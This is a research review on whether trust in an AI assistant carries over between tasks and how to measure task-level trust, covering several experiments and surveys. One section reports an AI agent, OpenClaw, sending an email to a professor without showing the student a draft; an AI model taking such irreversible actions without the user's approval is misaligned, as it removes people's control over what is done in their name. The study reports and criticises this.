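Trust in an AI assistant seems to carry over between unrelated tasks, but probably by less than the best-known result suggests. Biswas and colleagues found that when participants' expectations of the AI were 10 points higher after one task, their expectations before the next task were 3 to 4 points higher. Much of that link may come from people who expect a lot of AI whatever it does. A comparison in the same data that avoids this problem suggests an effect about half as large. Two earlier experiments found that an AI's weakness on one task can reduce people's use of it on another, although one of them also found the reverse. Erlei and Gadiraju worked on all three experiments, so the results are not fully independent.

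### Three tasks with fixed scores

The 240 participants, all adults in the United States, each completed ten items on each of the three tasks, for 7,200 trials in total. Biswas and colleagues prepared the AI's answers in advance, rather than having a language model answer the items, so that it got 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions right. They placed its mistakes at random points in each task. They also gave each participant one of the six possible task orders at random, so each task came first, second and third equally often.

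They scripted the AI's answers because a live model's accuracy shifts with the wording of a request, and they wanted every answer to be clearly right or wrong. After each item, participants learned whether the AI had been right, even if they had answered the item themselves.

The scores roughly follow the order of difficulty on public tests of these skills, but they do not describe any real chatbot. The grammar score of 30% is especially odd because participants only had to judge whether a sentence was correct, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Many participants probably did not expect an AI to do worse than that.

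To measure carryover, the researchers compared each participant's trust rating at the end of one task (the posterior) with their rating at the start of the next (the prior). Each person switched tasks twice, giving 480 pairs. Across all pairs, a posterior 10 points higher went with a prior 4.3 points higher. In the main analysis, which makes some allowance for each person's general level of trust, the figure was 3.0 points. The researchers had defined rational behaviour in advance as starting afresh on each task, but that standard is doubtful when the same system does all three tasks.

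### Optimism can look like carryover

Both figures could arise even if nobody's experience on one task affected their trust on the next. Suppose one participant always begins a task expecting the AI to get 80% of items right, and another always begins at 50%. After the grammar task, both lower their estimates by 20 points, to 60 and 30. When they start travel planning, their estimates return to 80 and 50. Neither has carried anything over, but the person with the higher posterior after grammar also has the higher prior for travel planning, and a 10-point difference in one goes with a 10-point difference in the other.

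The experiment gives good evidence that participants differed in this way. Before the tasks, they filled in a questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, on how readily they trust automation in general. Each extra point was associated with a prior 8.4 points higher across the tasks. Someone who scored 4 would start each task about 17 points above someone who scored 2.

To test whether stable differences between people could explain the carryover, Biswas and colleagues controlled for knowledge of AI and enjoyment of hard thinking, and the estimate hardly changed. But they did not control for readiness to trust automation, which had a much larger effect on priors in their own data. They could also have controlled for each participant's first prior, which shows how much that person expected of the AI before seeing any of its answers.

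The main analysis partly deals with the problem by estimating a general level of trust for each participant. But with only two switches per person, it cannot estimate that level precisely, and it pulls each estimate towards the group's average. The resulting 3.0 points therefore mixes differences between people with changes within the same person, and only the changes within a person can be carryover.

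An appendix table isolates those changes by comparing each participant's two switches with each other, so that being optimistic throughout no longer affects the result. The estimate falls to 0.4 points for every 10, with a margin of error from about −0.6 to 1.4, so the true value could easily be zero. The researchers do not discuss this figure when they describe their results.

| Ten points more of | Added to the next prior |
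|---|---|
| Previous posterior, all pairs pooled | 4.3 |
| Previous posterior, main analysis | 3.0 |
| Previous posterior, within the same person | 0.4 |
| Previous task's scripted accuracy | 0.9 |

The within-person estimate is probably too low, so it does not show that carryover is close to zero. Suppose a participant with no carryover normally expects 70% and ends her first task at 70. Before the second task she happens to feel hopeful and answers 80. Because people revise their beliefs slowly, the ten items bring her down only to 75. Before the third task she is back to 70. Her posterior rose by 5 points from the first task to the second, while the prior that followed each task fell by 10, from 80 to 70. The calculation treats this as negative carryover, although it was caused by one unusually high rating.

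Because each person switched tasks only twice, such accidents can cancel out a good deal of real carryover. They would matter less over 20 switches. Carelessness with the rating slider also weakens the estimate, because it makes the change in a person's posterior a less accurate measure of what she came to believe. The true figure probably lies between 0.4 and 3.0.

### What the random order adds

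The last row of the table avoids both problems. Which task each participant had just finished was random, so people who came from the grammar task should have been about as optimistic by temperament as people who came from the picture questions. If their next priors differed, the previous task was the cause.

People's expectations of the next task (their priors) differed only slightly. Each point of scripted accuracy on the previous task added 0.088 points to the next prior. The AI got nine out of ten picture questions right but only three out of ten grammar questions, a gap of 60 points, so coming from pictures instead of grammar raised the next prior by about 5 points. Allowing for sampling error, the effect could be from about 3 to 8 points.

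This figure is easy to miss because the main text reports that the previous task's accuracy had no significant effect. That result comes from an analysis that also holds the participant's posterior constant. Accuracy affects the next prior largely by changing the posterior, so holding the posterior constant removes most of that effect from the estimate. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy predicts the next prior when they leave out the posterior.

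The 5-point difference is not directly comparable with the headline result, which concerns beliefs rather than scripted scores. Together, two of the published analyses imply that participants' average posterior was roughly 33 points higher after the picture questions than after the grammar task. If that difference produced the 5-point difference in the next priors, about 1.6 points carried over for every 10. This rough estimate, calculated from rounded figures, falls between the estimate that is probably too high and the one that is probably too low.

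This experiment can't show whether the 5 points came from the AI's accuracy or from the tasks themselves, because the AI always scored 30% on grammar and 90% on pictures. Participants may have lowered their expectations because the AI made many mistakes, or because it made them on something that seems basic for a computer. A 30% score on picture questions might have lowered expectations less. The researchers say that varying the scores would have prevented the comparison they needed, in which the same person sees several levels of accuracy. But they could have kept that comparison by giving some people 30% on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and giving others the same three scores assigned to different tasks.

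Another of their results suggests that people had a general expectation of the AI that experience changed only a little. After adjustment for the previous posterior, average priors for the three tasks were within 3 points of one another. Participants seem to have expected about the same from the AI on grammar, travel and pictures, although its actual scores were 30 points apart. Their expectations therefore had poor resolution at the start of a task, but that is not in itself a sign of carryover.

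The same idea explains why people starting travel or pictures moved up from their previous posterior by 7 and 9 points more, respectively, than people starting grammar. Anyone starting the picture questions had just come from one of the two weaker tasks, and anyone starting grammar from one of the two stronger ones. If people mostly return to their usual level between tasks, those coming from a weaker task have further to rise, so the difference need not be a response to the new task.

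### Slow learning within a task

How long a carried-over belief lasts depends on how fast people learn from the new task. Biswas and colleagues compared how much participants revised their beliefs with how much they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence. That amount depends on how firmly a person holds the belief, which the researchers worked out from answers to the two hypothetical questions described earlier.

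Suppose a participant expects the AI to be right 70% of the time. She says that one correct answer would raise her estimate to 73, and one wrong answer would lower it to 63. Those two numbers are 10 points apart, and only one degree of firmness fits them:

firmness = 1 ÷ (0.73 − 0.63) − 1 = 9

She holds her belief as strongly as if she had already seen nine answers. Bayes' rule then determines how much each new answer should change that belief, and the changes get smaller as the answers accumulate.

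Participants moved in the right direction, but only about 52% as far as the rule required. For the first item of a task, the rule required the change that the participant had predicted, so people moved about half as far as they had said they would. The 52% figure comes from the strictest version of the analysis, which excluded inconsistent or impossible hypothetical answers and so used only 3,430 revisions from the 7,200 trials. Looser versions used up to 6,560 revisions and gave between 47% and 49%.

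The method may explain some of the shortfall. People find hypothetical questions hard to answer precisely, and errors in their answers make the benchmark less accurate, which usually makes people look less responsive than they are. However, the researchers note that psychologists have found the same cautious pattern since the 1960s in experiments without AI.

Slow learning makes even a small carryover last longer. Suppose good answers about pictures leave someone's prior for travel planning 5 points too high, and she holds it as firmly as if she had seen nine answers. If she followed Bayes' rule, her expectation after ten travel plans would still be about 2.4 points higher than if she had started at the right level. If she revised her beliefs half as far, it would be about 3.7 points higher. Both figures assume full feedback on every plan. The student with her chatbot does not get that, so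 her first expectation could last even longer.

### From belief to delegation

Carryover matters in practice only if it changes what people do. In this experiment, participants who believed the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. The relation was moderate. Someone who lets the AI answer half the time would let it answer about 55% of the time if her belief in its accuracy rose by 10 points. The relation held after the researchers controlled for people's general readiness to trust automation. It was strongest on grammar and weakest on pictures, where people already let the AI answer many of the items.

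By contrast, among people with the same belief about the AI, those who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often. This agrees with Lee and See's older account, in which people compare a machine with themselves.

People's prior belief about the AI going into the next task was about 5 points higher when the previous task was pictures rather than grammar. A rise of that size would take someone from letting the AI answer half the time to letting it answer about 52% of the time. This estimate combines two separate results, because Biswas and colleagues linked beliefs to choices within a task and did not test directly whether the previous task changed people's choices.

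An effect of two percentage points on the first item of a new task would be hard for any one user to notice. Outside the laboratory, the effect could be larger if people have formed stronger opinions over months of use, or smaller because they can try an assistant on a new kind of work and stop if they dislike the result.

### A forecaster that is good at one crop

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested behaviour more directly in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked whether people's decision to hand one task to an AI depends on how well it does another. Under a principle they call choice independence, it should not. A person who would let the AI do task A when it is good at both A and B should still let it do A when it is good at A but bad at B, provided that its performance on B gives no information about its performance on A.

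The 611 participants played farmers forecasting how much water two invented crops would need. For each forecast, they saw the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed. One crop was easy because participants were told that wind mattered a great deal and temperature did not matter at all. For the other, they got no hint and had to work out the pattern from examples.

Participants first saw 20 past rounds, with the AI's forecasts and errors for both crops, and then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they made a forecast for each crop and decided whether to keep it or use the AI's forecast without seeing it. The closer the chosen forecast was to the truth, the more they could earn.

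The AI forecast one crop as accurately as possible in every group. It forecast the other crop equally well in some groups and made large errors on it in the rest. The researchers ran this comparison twice, each time with a different kind of unpredictable variation in the crops' needs. In one version, every round had a small random disturbance. In the other, four rounds out of five had none and the fifth could have a large one. The table gives the share of forecasts that participants handed to the AI for a crop it always forecast as accurately as possible.

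| Crop and type of disturbance | AI good at both crops | AI bad at the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crop, small and constant | 46% | 35% |
| Easy crop, rare and large | 52% | 41% |
| Hard crop, small and constant | 78% | 73% |
| Hard crop, rare and large | 71% | 82% |

When the AI did badly on the hard crop, participants used it less for the easy one, by 11 percentage points in both versions. This made their forecasts less accurate, because the AI's forecasts for the easy crop were off by about 2.5 to 3 units on average, while participants' own were off by 8 to 9. The evidence for the drop in the second version is weaker, because in the researchers' stricter analysis it was statistically significant only after they controlled for people's skill with numbers and attitude to risk.

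Participants' optimism cannot explain these differences, because Erlei and colleagues assigned people to groups at random. The AI's accuracy on the crop in question was also the same in both columns. Participants took the AI's performance elsewhere into account even though they had already seen it forecast that crop for 30 rounds.

People took the AI's performance on the other crop into account much less than its performance on the crop itself. When the AI was bad at the hard crop, the share of hard-crop forecasts that people gave it fell from 78% to about 37% in one version and from 71% to about 32% in the other. (The 37% and 32% figures are averages of two subgroups that the researchers report separately.) The drop for the easy crop was a little over a quarter as large as the drop for the hard crop.

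Distrust did not clearly spread from the easy crop to the hard one. When the AI was bad at the easy crop, participants in the first version used it slightly less for the hard crop, though the difference could be due to chance. In the second version they used it 11 points more, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. Participants in that group rated the AI lower on overall trust and reliability but had more confidence in its forecasts for the hard crop. They may have come to see it as a specialist, much as people with one voice assistant in the smart-home experiment came to trust it more in the rooms where it still worked after it started to fail in the living room.

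In the version with rare disturbances, people who saw the AI fail on the hard crop used it less than people who had seen no failure, even though both groups were about equally confident in its easy-crop forecasts and judged its accuracy about the same. An experiment that asked only for accuracy estimates would have found no carryover here.

Both tasks involved forecasting how much water a crop needs from the same three numbers, and participants saw them side by side. The tasks were unrelated in the sense that the researchers set the errors in each one separately. But a participant could reasonably think of both as one skill, which she could not easily do with questions about verbs and museum opening times.

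### A writing assistant in two languages

The third experiment, reported in *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs for Persuasive Co-Writing* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), used a live language model. Thirty-two bilingual people in writing-related jobs each wrote two advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund, one in English and one in Spanish. Half wrote the English one first. All could use an assistant built on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the writers of the most persuasive advertisements earned a bonus.

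On a test of following instructions, the model scored 75% in English and 43% in Spanish on the first request, though it paraphrased about equally well in both languages. The researchers expected people who used the Spanish version first to have a lower opinion of the assistant and to use it less when they switched to English.

The study's main measure was how often writers asked the assistant to draft new text. The 16 people who started in English did so 28 times for their English advertisement, while the 16 who had already written in Spanish did so only ten times for theirs (p = 0.04). The second group's finished English texts also had less in common with the assistant's output. For the Spanish advertisement, people who had already worked in English used the assistant for drafting more than those who started in Spanish (p = 0.017). Tiredness or practice is unlikely to explain both results,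 because either one should have changed the second advertisement in the same direction in both languages.

The people who started in English used the drafting tool a lot in both languages, and those who started in Spanish used it little in both. Chance would explain this pattern just as well as carryover if the first group happened to include a few more people who like such tools. With 28 uses among 16 people, two or three enthusiasts could account for much of the difference. A larger sample would make such an imbalance less likely, and measuring how much each person used the tool beforehand would help rule it out.

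The experiment also compares one kind of work in two languages, which is a narrower change than going from grammar to travel. The writers received no marks for the assistant's output, so they had to judge it by reading it. This is closer to ordinary use than the other two experiments, but it leaves open whether the Spanish drafts disappointed the writers. The difference in use had no visible effect on donations. When 720 people read the charity's own statement or an advertisement and decided how much to give, the order in which the writers had used the two languages made no difference to the amount.

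### Do failures spread more than successes?

Many researchers expect a bad experience to carry over more than a good one, because people often react strongly when they see an algorithm make a mistake. Biswas and colleagues cite several studies of this reaction, along with Richardson and colleagues' finding that one algorithm's bad performance puts people off unrelated ones. But a study has to include successes as well as failures to show that failures carry over more.

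Even a perfectly rational user would often react more strongly to one wrong answer than to one right answer. The participant in the earlier example, who expected the AI to be right 70% of the time, would lower her estimate by 7 points after a mistake but raise it by only 3 after a success, because the mistake is more surprising. If the AI is right 70% of the time, these changes balance out, since seven rises of 3 points equal three falls of 7. Someone who expected only 30% would react more strongly to a success. A strong reaction to one failure therefore doesn't prove a bias against AI. If a fixed share of each change carried over to other tasks, a failure that changed trust more than a success on one task would also do so on the others.

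Erlei and colleagues started with an AI that was good at both crops and then made it worse at one. They did not test what happens when an AI that has been mediocre at one crop becomes excellent at the other. The AI's failures also had inconsistent effects. In one case, a failure at one crop increased use of the AI for the other.

Of the three experiments, only the writing experiment has published results for both directions, because each language had a group that used it first, with no earlier experience of the tool. Compared with these groups, people who started with the weaker language used the tool less in the stronger one, and people who started with the stronger language used it more in the weaker one. If those differences are real, both good and bad experiences carry over. With 16 people in each group, the experiment is much too small to show which carries over more.

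Data from the 2026 experiment could help show whether failure carries over more than success, although its published analyses assume that each extra point of accuracy has the same effect at every level. About 80 participants began with travel planning, before they had seen the AI do anything. About 40 began it after seeing the AI only fail at most of the grammar items, and another 40 after seeing it only succeed at most of the picture questions. If, for example, the grammar group's priors for travel planning were 6 points lower than the first group's, and the picture group's were only 1 point higher, that would suggest that failure spreads further in this setting. Some doubt would remain because each task was always paired with the same score.

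## How should trust be measured when one assistant does many tasks?

A study can detect carryover only if it records people's trust in each task separately. The standard questionnaires on trust in machines produce one score for the whole system. A single score is enough to compare two products, but two users with the same score may trust a chatbot with different tasks.

### One score for "the system"

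The most popular questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "The system is reliable", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 statements, according to *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), a page in the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires about human-robot interaction. They include "The system works reliably" and "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems". The second is about automated systems in general, and statements like it help researchers separate a person's readiness to trust from their opinion of one machine.

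To rate "The system is reliable", the student has to give one number for the chatbot's grammar, photograph answers and day plans. She may average her views of them or think only of whatever she asked for last, and the researcher can't tell which.

Scales written for language models can be broader still. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, gave 1,000 Americans eight statements about "LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots. They kept six, including "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people". One of the two they dropped, "LLMs perform the tasks mostly with competence and precision, without hallucinations", was most directly about whether the models do good work. They judged that the remaining statements captured the same information. They acknowledge that their scale does not distinguish between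 models and that trust may change with context.

The scale also partly measures how much people use LLMs. One of its six statements is "I invest plenty of time developing and improving my prompts to interact with LLMs". Someone who has never used a chatbot has to disagree, however much she would trust one. On a range of 6 to 30, non-users averaged 7.4 and users 14.6, so some of that gap probably reflects experience rather than trust.

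In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), participants named the model they used most and rated eight statements about "my primary LLM", including one on the accuracy of its information and one on the security of personal data. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, giving a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect consistency. A high alpha, which researchers often take as a sign that a scale measures a single attitude, does not show that people trust their chatbot equally for every task. A user who trusts her chatbot to correct her grammar but not to plan her day can still answer consistently if she has the same mix of tasks in mind throughout.

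### The parts of a rating

A researcher can replace "the system" with a task and ask people to rate, say, "The assistant's day plans are reliable". A simple model divides each such rating into parts:

rating = overall average + person effect + task effect + person-by-task effect + error

The person effect is how much more or less someone trusts the assistant across all tasks than other people do. The task effect is how much more or less people in general trust it on one task than on the others. The person-by-task effect is a person's lasting opinion of the assistant on one task, beyond what the first two effects explain. Error covers passing influences, such as a careless click or a bad mood.

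In the table below, which uses invented data, three users each give three trust ratings from 0 to 100. Each user's answer to a global question is the average of their three ratings.

| User | Grammar | Photographs | Day plans | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Flatmate | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Sister | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

All three people have a global score of 60, so their person effects are all 0. The task effects are +10 for grammar, 0 for photographs and −10 for day plans. The student's score of 90 for grammar is therefore 60 (the overall average) + 0 (her person effect) + 10 (the task effect) + 20. If there is no measurement error, the last 20 is her own opinion of the chatbot's grammar. The flatmate's 50 for grammar is 60 + 0 + 10 − 20. If the chatbot is good at grammar and bad at day plans, he relies on it most where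 it is worst, but a global scale would give him the same score as the student. The task averages would also hide his opinion, because they are higher for grammar than for day plans.

But the student's extra 20 points could be an error. With only one rating from each person on each task, a researcher cannot separate the person-by-task effect from error. If the student rates the assistant's grammar at 90 today and 88 next week, she probably does have a high opinion of it, but if she rates it at 50 next week, her two ratings average 70, the same as everyone else's.

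If many users rate the same tasks more than once, researchers can estimate how much of the variation left after removing the person and task effects is stable. Suppose single ratings have a leftover variance of 400, or a standard deviation of 20 points. If repeated ratings of the same task by the same person have a variance of 300, that part is error, and the other 100 is the person-by-task effect, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two ratings have to be close enough together that nothing has changed the person's mind, but far enough apart that she doesn't just remember her first answer. Researchers can also ask about the same task in two differently worded questions.

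This model has no separate term for carryover. If a chatbot ruins someone's essay and she then trusts it less on every task, a single survey will show a low person effect, just as it would for someone who was sceptical from the start. Researchers need an experiment rather than a survey to tell the two cases apart.

Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, found in a single experiment that trust varied with both the person and the task. They asked 280 Italians to imagine using AI for insurance, medicine and personal relationships, once to generate something and once to recommend something. Participants trusted AI least with relationships, and they trusted it more to recommend than to generate. Those with a more favourable attitude to AI generally gave higher trust ratings. But each person rated trust only once per scenario, so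 the experiment could not separate personal opinions about a scenario from noise. Participants also had not used any of the imagined systems, so their ratings could not reflect experience with them.

### What students trust ChatGPT to do

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, of whom 77 studied computer science. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5, both overall and for each of 11 tasks. The last column of the table shows how closely students' trust on each task followed their overall trust, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the students rank in the same order on both.

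| Task | Average trust | Correlation with overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Explaining | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Editing | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
| Writing | 2.79 | 0.16 |
| Translating | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 | 0.00 |
| Solving problems | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 | 0.13 |
| Finding sources | 2.19 | 0.31 |

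Most of the correlations are close to zero. In Bouyzourn and Birch's study, students' overall trust in ChatGPT was almost unrelated to whether they trusted its summaries. Overall trust in ChatGPT correlated more strongly with overall trust in language models (0.59) than with answers to any question about what ChatGPT does.

Noise partly explains the weak correlations between tasks. Students answered only one question per task, and careless answers make any correlation look weaker. If repeated answers to each question correlated at only 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 between two questions would appear as 0.3. Students may also have rated tasks they had never given to ChatGPT, since translation, entertainment and finding sources were among the less common uses. But noise is unlikely to have turned a strong correlation into −0.04.

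Overall trust averaged about 3.2, higher than the average for any single task, so students were not just averaging their opinions of the 11 tasks. The scale labels may have contributed, because the highest rating was "very high" for overall trust and "completely" for each task. Students may also have answered the overall question by thinking of whatever they trusted ChatGPT to do best. If one student rates coding at 5 and summarising at 1, and another does the reverse, both can give 5 overall although each task averages 3.

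Bouyzourn and Birch pay most attention to the correlation for finding sources, because ChatGPT was known for inventing references. They see it as a sign of automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's answers, and suggest that students mistook confidence for accuracy. Their data do not support this very well, because students trusted ChatGPT less for sources than for anything else, so many of them probably knew about the problem. The correlation shows only that students who distrusted its sources less tended to trust it more overall. With 115 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.47, a range that includes the correlations for solving problems and gathering information.

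An interview with one of the students gives a better idea of how trust might spread. Ishaan, a postgraduate, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but then found that the references it gave did not exist. "I realised I can't trust it for more complex situations," he said, though he still trusted it to correct grammar. This would mean that his distrust carried over from references to other difficult work but not to easy work, and a one-time survey could not detect that.

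### An agent that sends emails

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, claim that people set their trust "per task, not per agent". In their study, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages from the user's computer. After each of five tasks, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures, three of which appear below.

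| Task, in the order students did them | Trust | Success | Wanting to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 4.80 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 3.70 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 4.70 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 4.30 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 4.80 | 2.40 |

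Trust differed between the tasks by more than chance would explain (p = .003), but nearly all of the difference came from the email task. The other four averages were within 0.15 of one another. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between people's rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was .20. With 20 students, that means the average correlation between two students' rankings was only about 0.16. In the model's terms, the task effect was modest. The students may also have had strong personal opinions about particular tasks, but each rated trust only once per task, so those opinions can't be separated from noise.

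The email also differed from the other tasks in more than difficulty. OpenClaw sent it to a professor without showing the student a draft, and the student could not take it back. In the submission check, where a mistake could have done more harm, the agent only gave its opinion and submitted nothing. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students objected to an action they could not undo, rather than to poor work. In written comments, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. The students did not report a significantly greater need to check the email than the other results, which also fits this explanation.

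The success ratings are harder to reconcile with it. The email scored about 0.95 points lower on success than the average of the other four tasks, and about 0.78 lower on trust. Students may have trusted the agent less with email partly because they thought it did the job less well, or their annoyance at the missing preview may have lowered both ratings. A wish for approval can itself reflect doubts about competence, such as whether the agent knows what belongs in the email. One participant had told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to review it, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

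Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways at once, and that their main result partly reflects reactions to a version of OpenClaw that sends without asking. They call for an experiment that separately varies whether an action can be reversed and whether others can see it. They also suggest that expectations of competence may carry over between tasks, as Biswas and colleagues found, while people's wish for control stays specific to each task. This explanation is more plausible than the claim that people set their trust separately for each task.

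Differences between task averages do not rule out carryover. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. Trust averaged 3.90 on the task before the email and 3.95 on the internship comparison after it. No comparison group skipped the email, so these averages can't show whether it affected trust in the next task. If students who skipped the email would also have rated the internship comparison 3.95, nothing carried over. If they would have rated it 4.3, the email lowered trust in that task by 0.35 points, even though the task still scored much higher than the email.

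The study also does not show that students were well calibrated, although Pochampally and colleagues use that word. They recorded how successful the students thought the agent was, not how often it was right.

### Choosing an assistant for each task

Some people choose different assistants for different tasks. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for the company Profound in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%. But for coding, Claude's share was 33%, close to ChatGPT's 39%, while Gemini's was 15%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), another user survey, also found that Claude led in technical tasks, ChatGPT in learning and communication, and Gemini in creating content.

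About 43% of Zou's respondents used different main assistants for at least two of six kinds of task, but they may trust those assistants' abilities equally. Someone may use Claude for code because a colleague recommended it, and ChatGPT for everything else out of habit. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, ChatGPT's users rated its interface design highest among their reasons for using it. Employers and schools also make some of these choices. Only 28% of the paid Microsoft Copilot plans in Zou's survey were personal, so heavy use of Copilot for work is weak evidence of whether its users trust it.

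Refusing to use AI for a task isn't a clear sign of distrust either. Among people who declined to use it for companionship, the main reason was distrust. For personal advice it was concern about data, for creative tasks it was a preference for doing the work themselves, and for coding, work and factual questions it was cost. Counting every refusal as distrust would therefore be wrong for most of these tasks.

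A general question about trust in AI was also uninformative in Zou's survey, because 35% to 37% of each major assistant's users said they trusted AI. Differences appeared when people ranked the providers. Of the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. But this ranking compares companies rather than tasks, so it doesn't show whether someone trusts Claude's code more than its travel advice.

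### Ratings, estimates and choices

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues) divides measures of trust into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals. For an assistant that does many tasks, the practical measures are users' trust ratings, their estimates of its accuracy and their decisions about whether to delegate.

Ratings are quick to collect, and they can cover concerns other than accuracy, such as privacy. They can't show whether someone trusts an assistant too much, because there is no correct rating to compare them with. A 4 out of 5 for day plans does not translate into a success rate, and two people with the same level of trust may give different ratings. The form of the questionnaire may also affect the answers. A list of 11 tasks encourages people to make distinctions they might not make in ordinary use, while a question about "the system" discourages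 them.

Researchers can instead ask people how many of the assistant's next ten daily plans will be free of errors, then compare the answer directly with the assistant's performance. An estimate of seven is too high if the true figure is three. Repeating the question for other tasks measures resolution as well as calibration. The belief ratings that Biswas and colleagues collected work this way. The method suits grammar better than idea generation, where people may disagree about what counts as right. It also misses some of what matters in the OpenClaw study, because a student can expect the agent to write a good email and still not want the agent to send it.

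Delegation shows what people do when something is at stake, but it also depends on their confidence in their own ability. If the student expects the chatbot to get 70% of day plans right, she may let it plan her day in a strange city, where she would get only half right herself, but not in her home town, where she would get 95% right. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues also caution in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that trust may not perfectly predict reliance. Carryover can also appear in people's choices but not in their estimates, as in one version of the crop-forecasting experiment.

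A good study would therefore record, for each task, the user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy, her estimate of her own, whether she delegates when a wrong answer would have consequences for her, and how often the assistant is actually right. If the assistant can take actions, the study would separately record whether she wants to approve them. It would collect the estimates at least twice before she starts, to measure the noise in them, and again after she has used the assistant for one task. A final question about her overall trust in the assistant would show whether general trust predicts anything that the task-level answers do not.

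To measure carryover, the researchers would randomly assign people to see the assistant do well or badly on one task, then ask how well they expected it to do on a second task they hadn't yet seen it try. Unlike Biswas and colleagues, they would also vary which task the assistant did badly. Suppose people's estimates average 80 for grammar and 60 for day plans after good grammar corrections, and 40 for grammar and 52 for day plans after bad ones. The 40-point difference in grammar has produced an 8-point difference in day plans, so a fifth of it has carried over.

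## Does trust travel further between similar tasks?

In one experiment, people who watched a robot at work changed their trust in it more for tasks similar to what they had seen than for different ones. Later studies with robots gave weaker or conflicting results. Few researchers have tested the question directly with chatbots, and it is harder to decide which chatbot tasks count as similar.

### A bottle of soda and a can of chips

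Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested 32 people in two settings. In one, a real robot with an arm did household jobs in a lab laid out like a studio flat. In the other, participants sat in a simulated self-driving car using a virtual-reality headset. Each setting had 12 tasks in two categories. The robot picked up objects or moved around the room, and the car parked or drove through junctions and roundabouts.

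Participants sorted the 12 tasks by category and into an easier and a harder half. The experimenters counted tasks in the same category as similar, rather than asking participants to rate similarity on a scale. Participants agreed about the categories but not always about difficulty. For instance, some thought a lemon would be harder for the robot to pick up than a glass.

They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to do three particular tasks. Next they watched it either succeed at or fail at two other tasks, both from one category. The failures were mild, such as not grasping the object or going to the wrong place. Finally, participants rated their trust in the robot on the same three tasks again. Two of these tasks were in the category they had just watched and one was in the other.

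In both settings, trust ratings changed more for tasks in the category participants had watched. Afterwards, their trust in a similar household task differed from their trust in the task they had seen by an average of 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points for a task from the other category. Participants' explanations fit this pattern. One woman who had seen the robot pick up a bottle trusted it with a can of chips because the two had similar shapes. A man who had seen failures distrusted it with a task he called "highly similar to the last two failed tasks".

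Soh and colleagues also report that trust changed, though by less, for tasks in the other category. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they ignored the direction of each change, counting a one-point rise or fall as 1. Someone who carelessly answered 5 the first time and 4 the second would have added to the average. By this measure, a group that had watched nothing would probably have shown some change too, but the experiment had no such group. Carelessness is less likely to explain the difference between the categories, since it should affect both about equally. However, participants had sorted the tasks into categories shortly before, which may have encouraged them to treat the categories differently.

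The results on difficulty are unclear. Soh and colleagues report that, after a success, trust spread more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their driving results support this, but the household averages they print show the opposite, perhaps because they accidentally swapped two numbers. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

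Participants' scores on a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks from the other category. Squaring these correlations shows that general trust accounts for about 87% of the variation in trust for the most similar tasks and 25% to 36% for the others. People who had just watched the robot pick things up were probably thinking of that when they answered the general questionnaire.

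### Tasks as points in space

Soh and colleagues built several computer models to predict these ratings. One of them treats tasks as points in a space, in which a result on one task changes trust most for the tasks nearest to it. It works in four steps:

1. The program turns the description of each task, such as "pick and place a glass cup", into a list of 50 numbers. It does this by averaging standard lists for the individual words, in which words with related uses have similar numbers.
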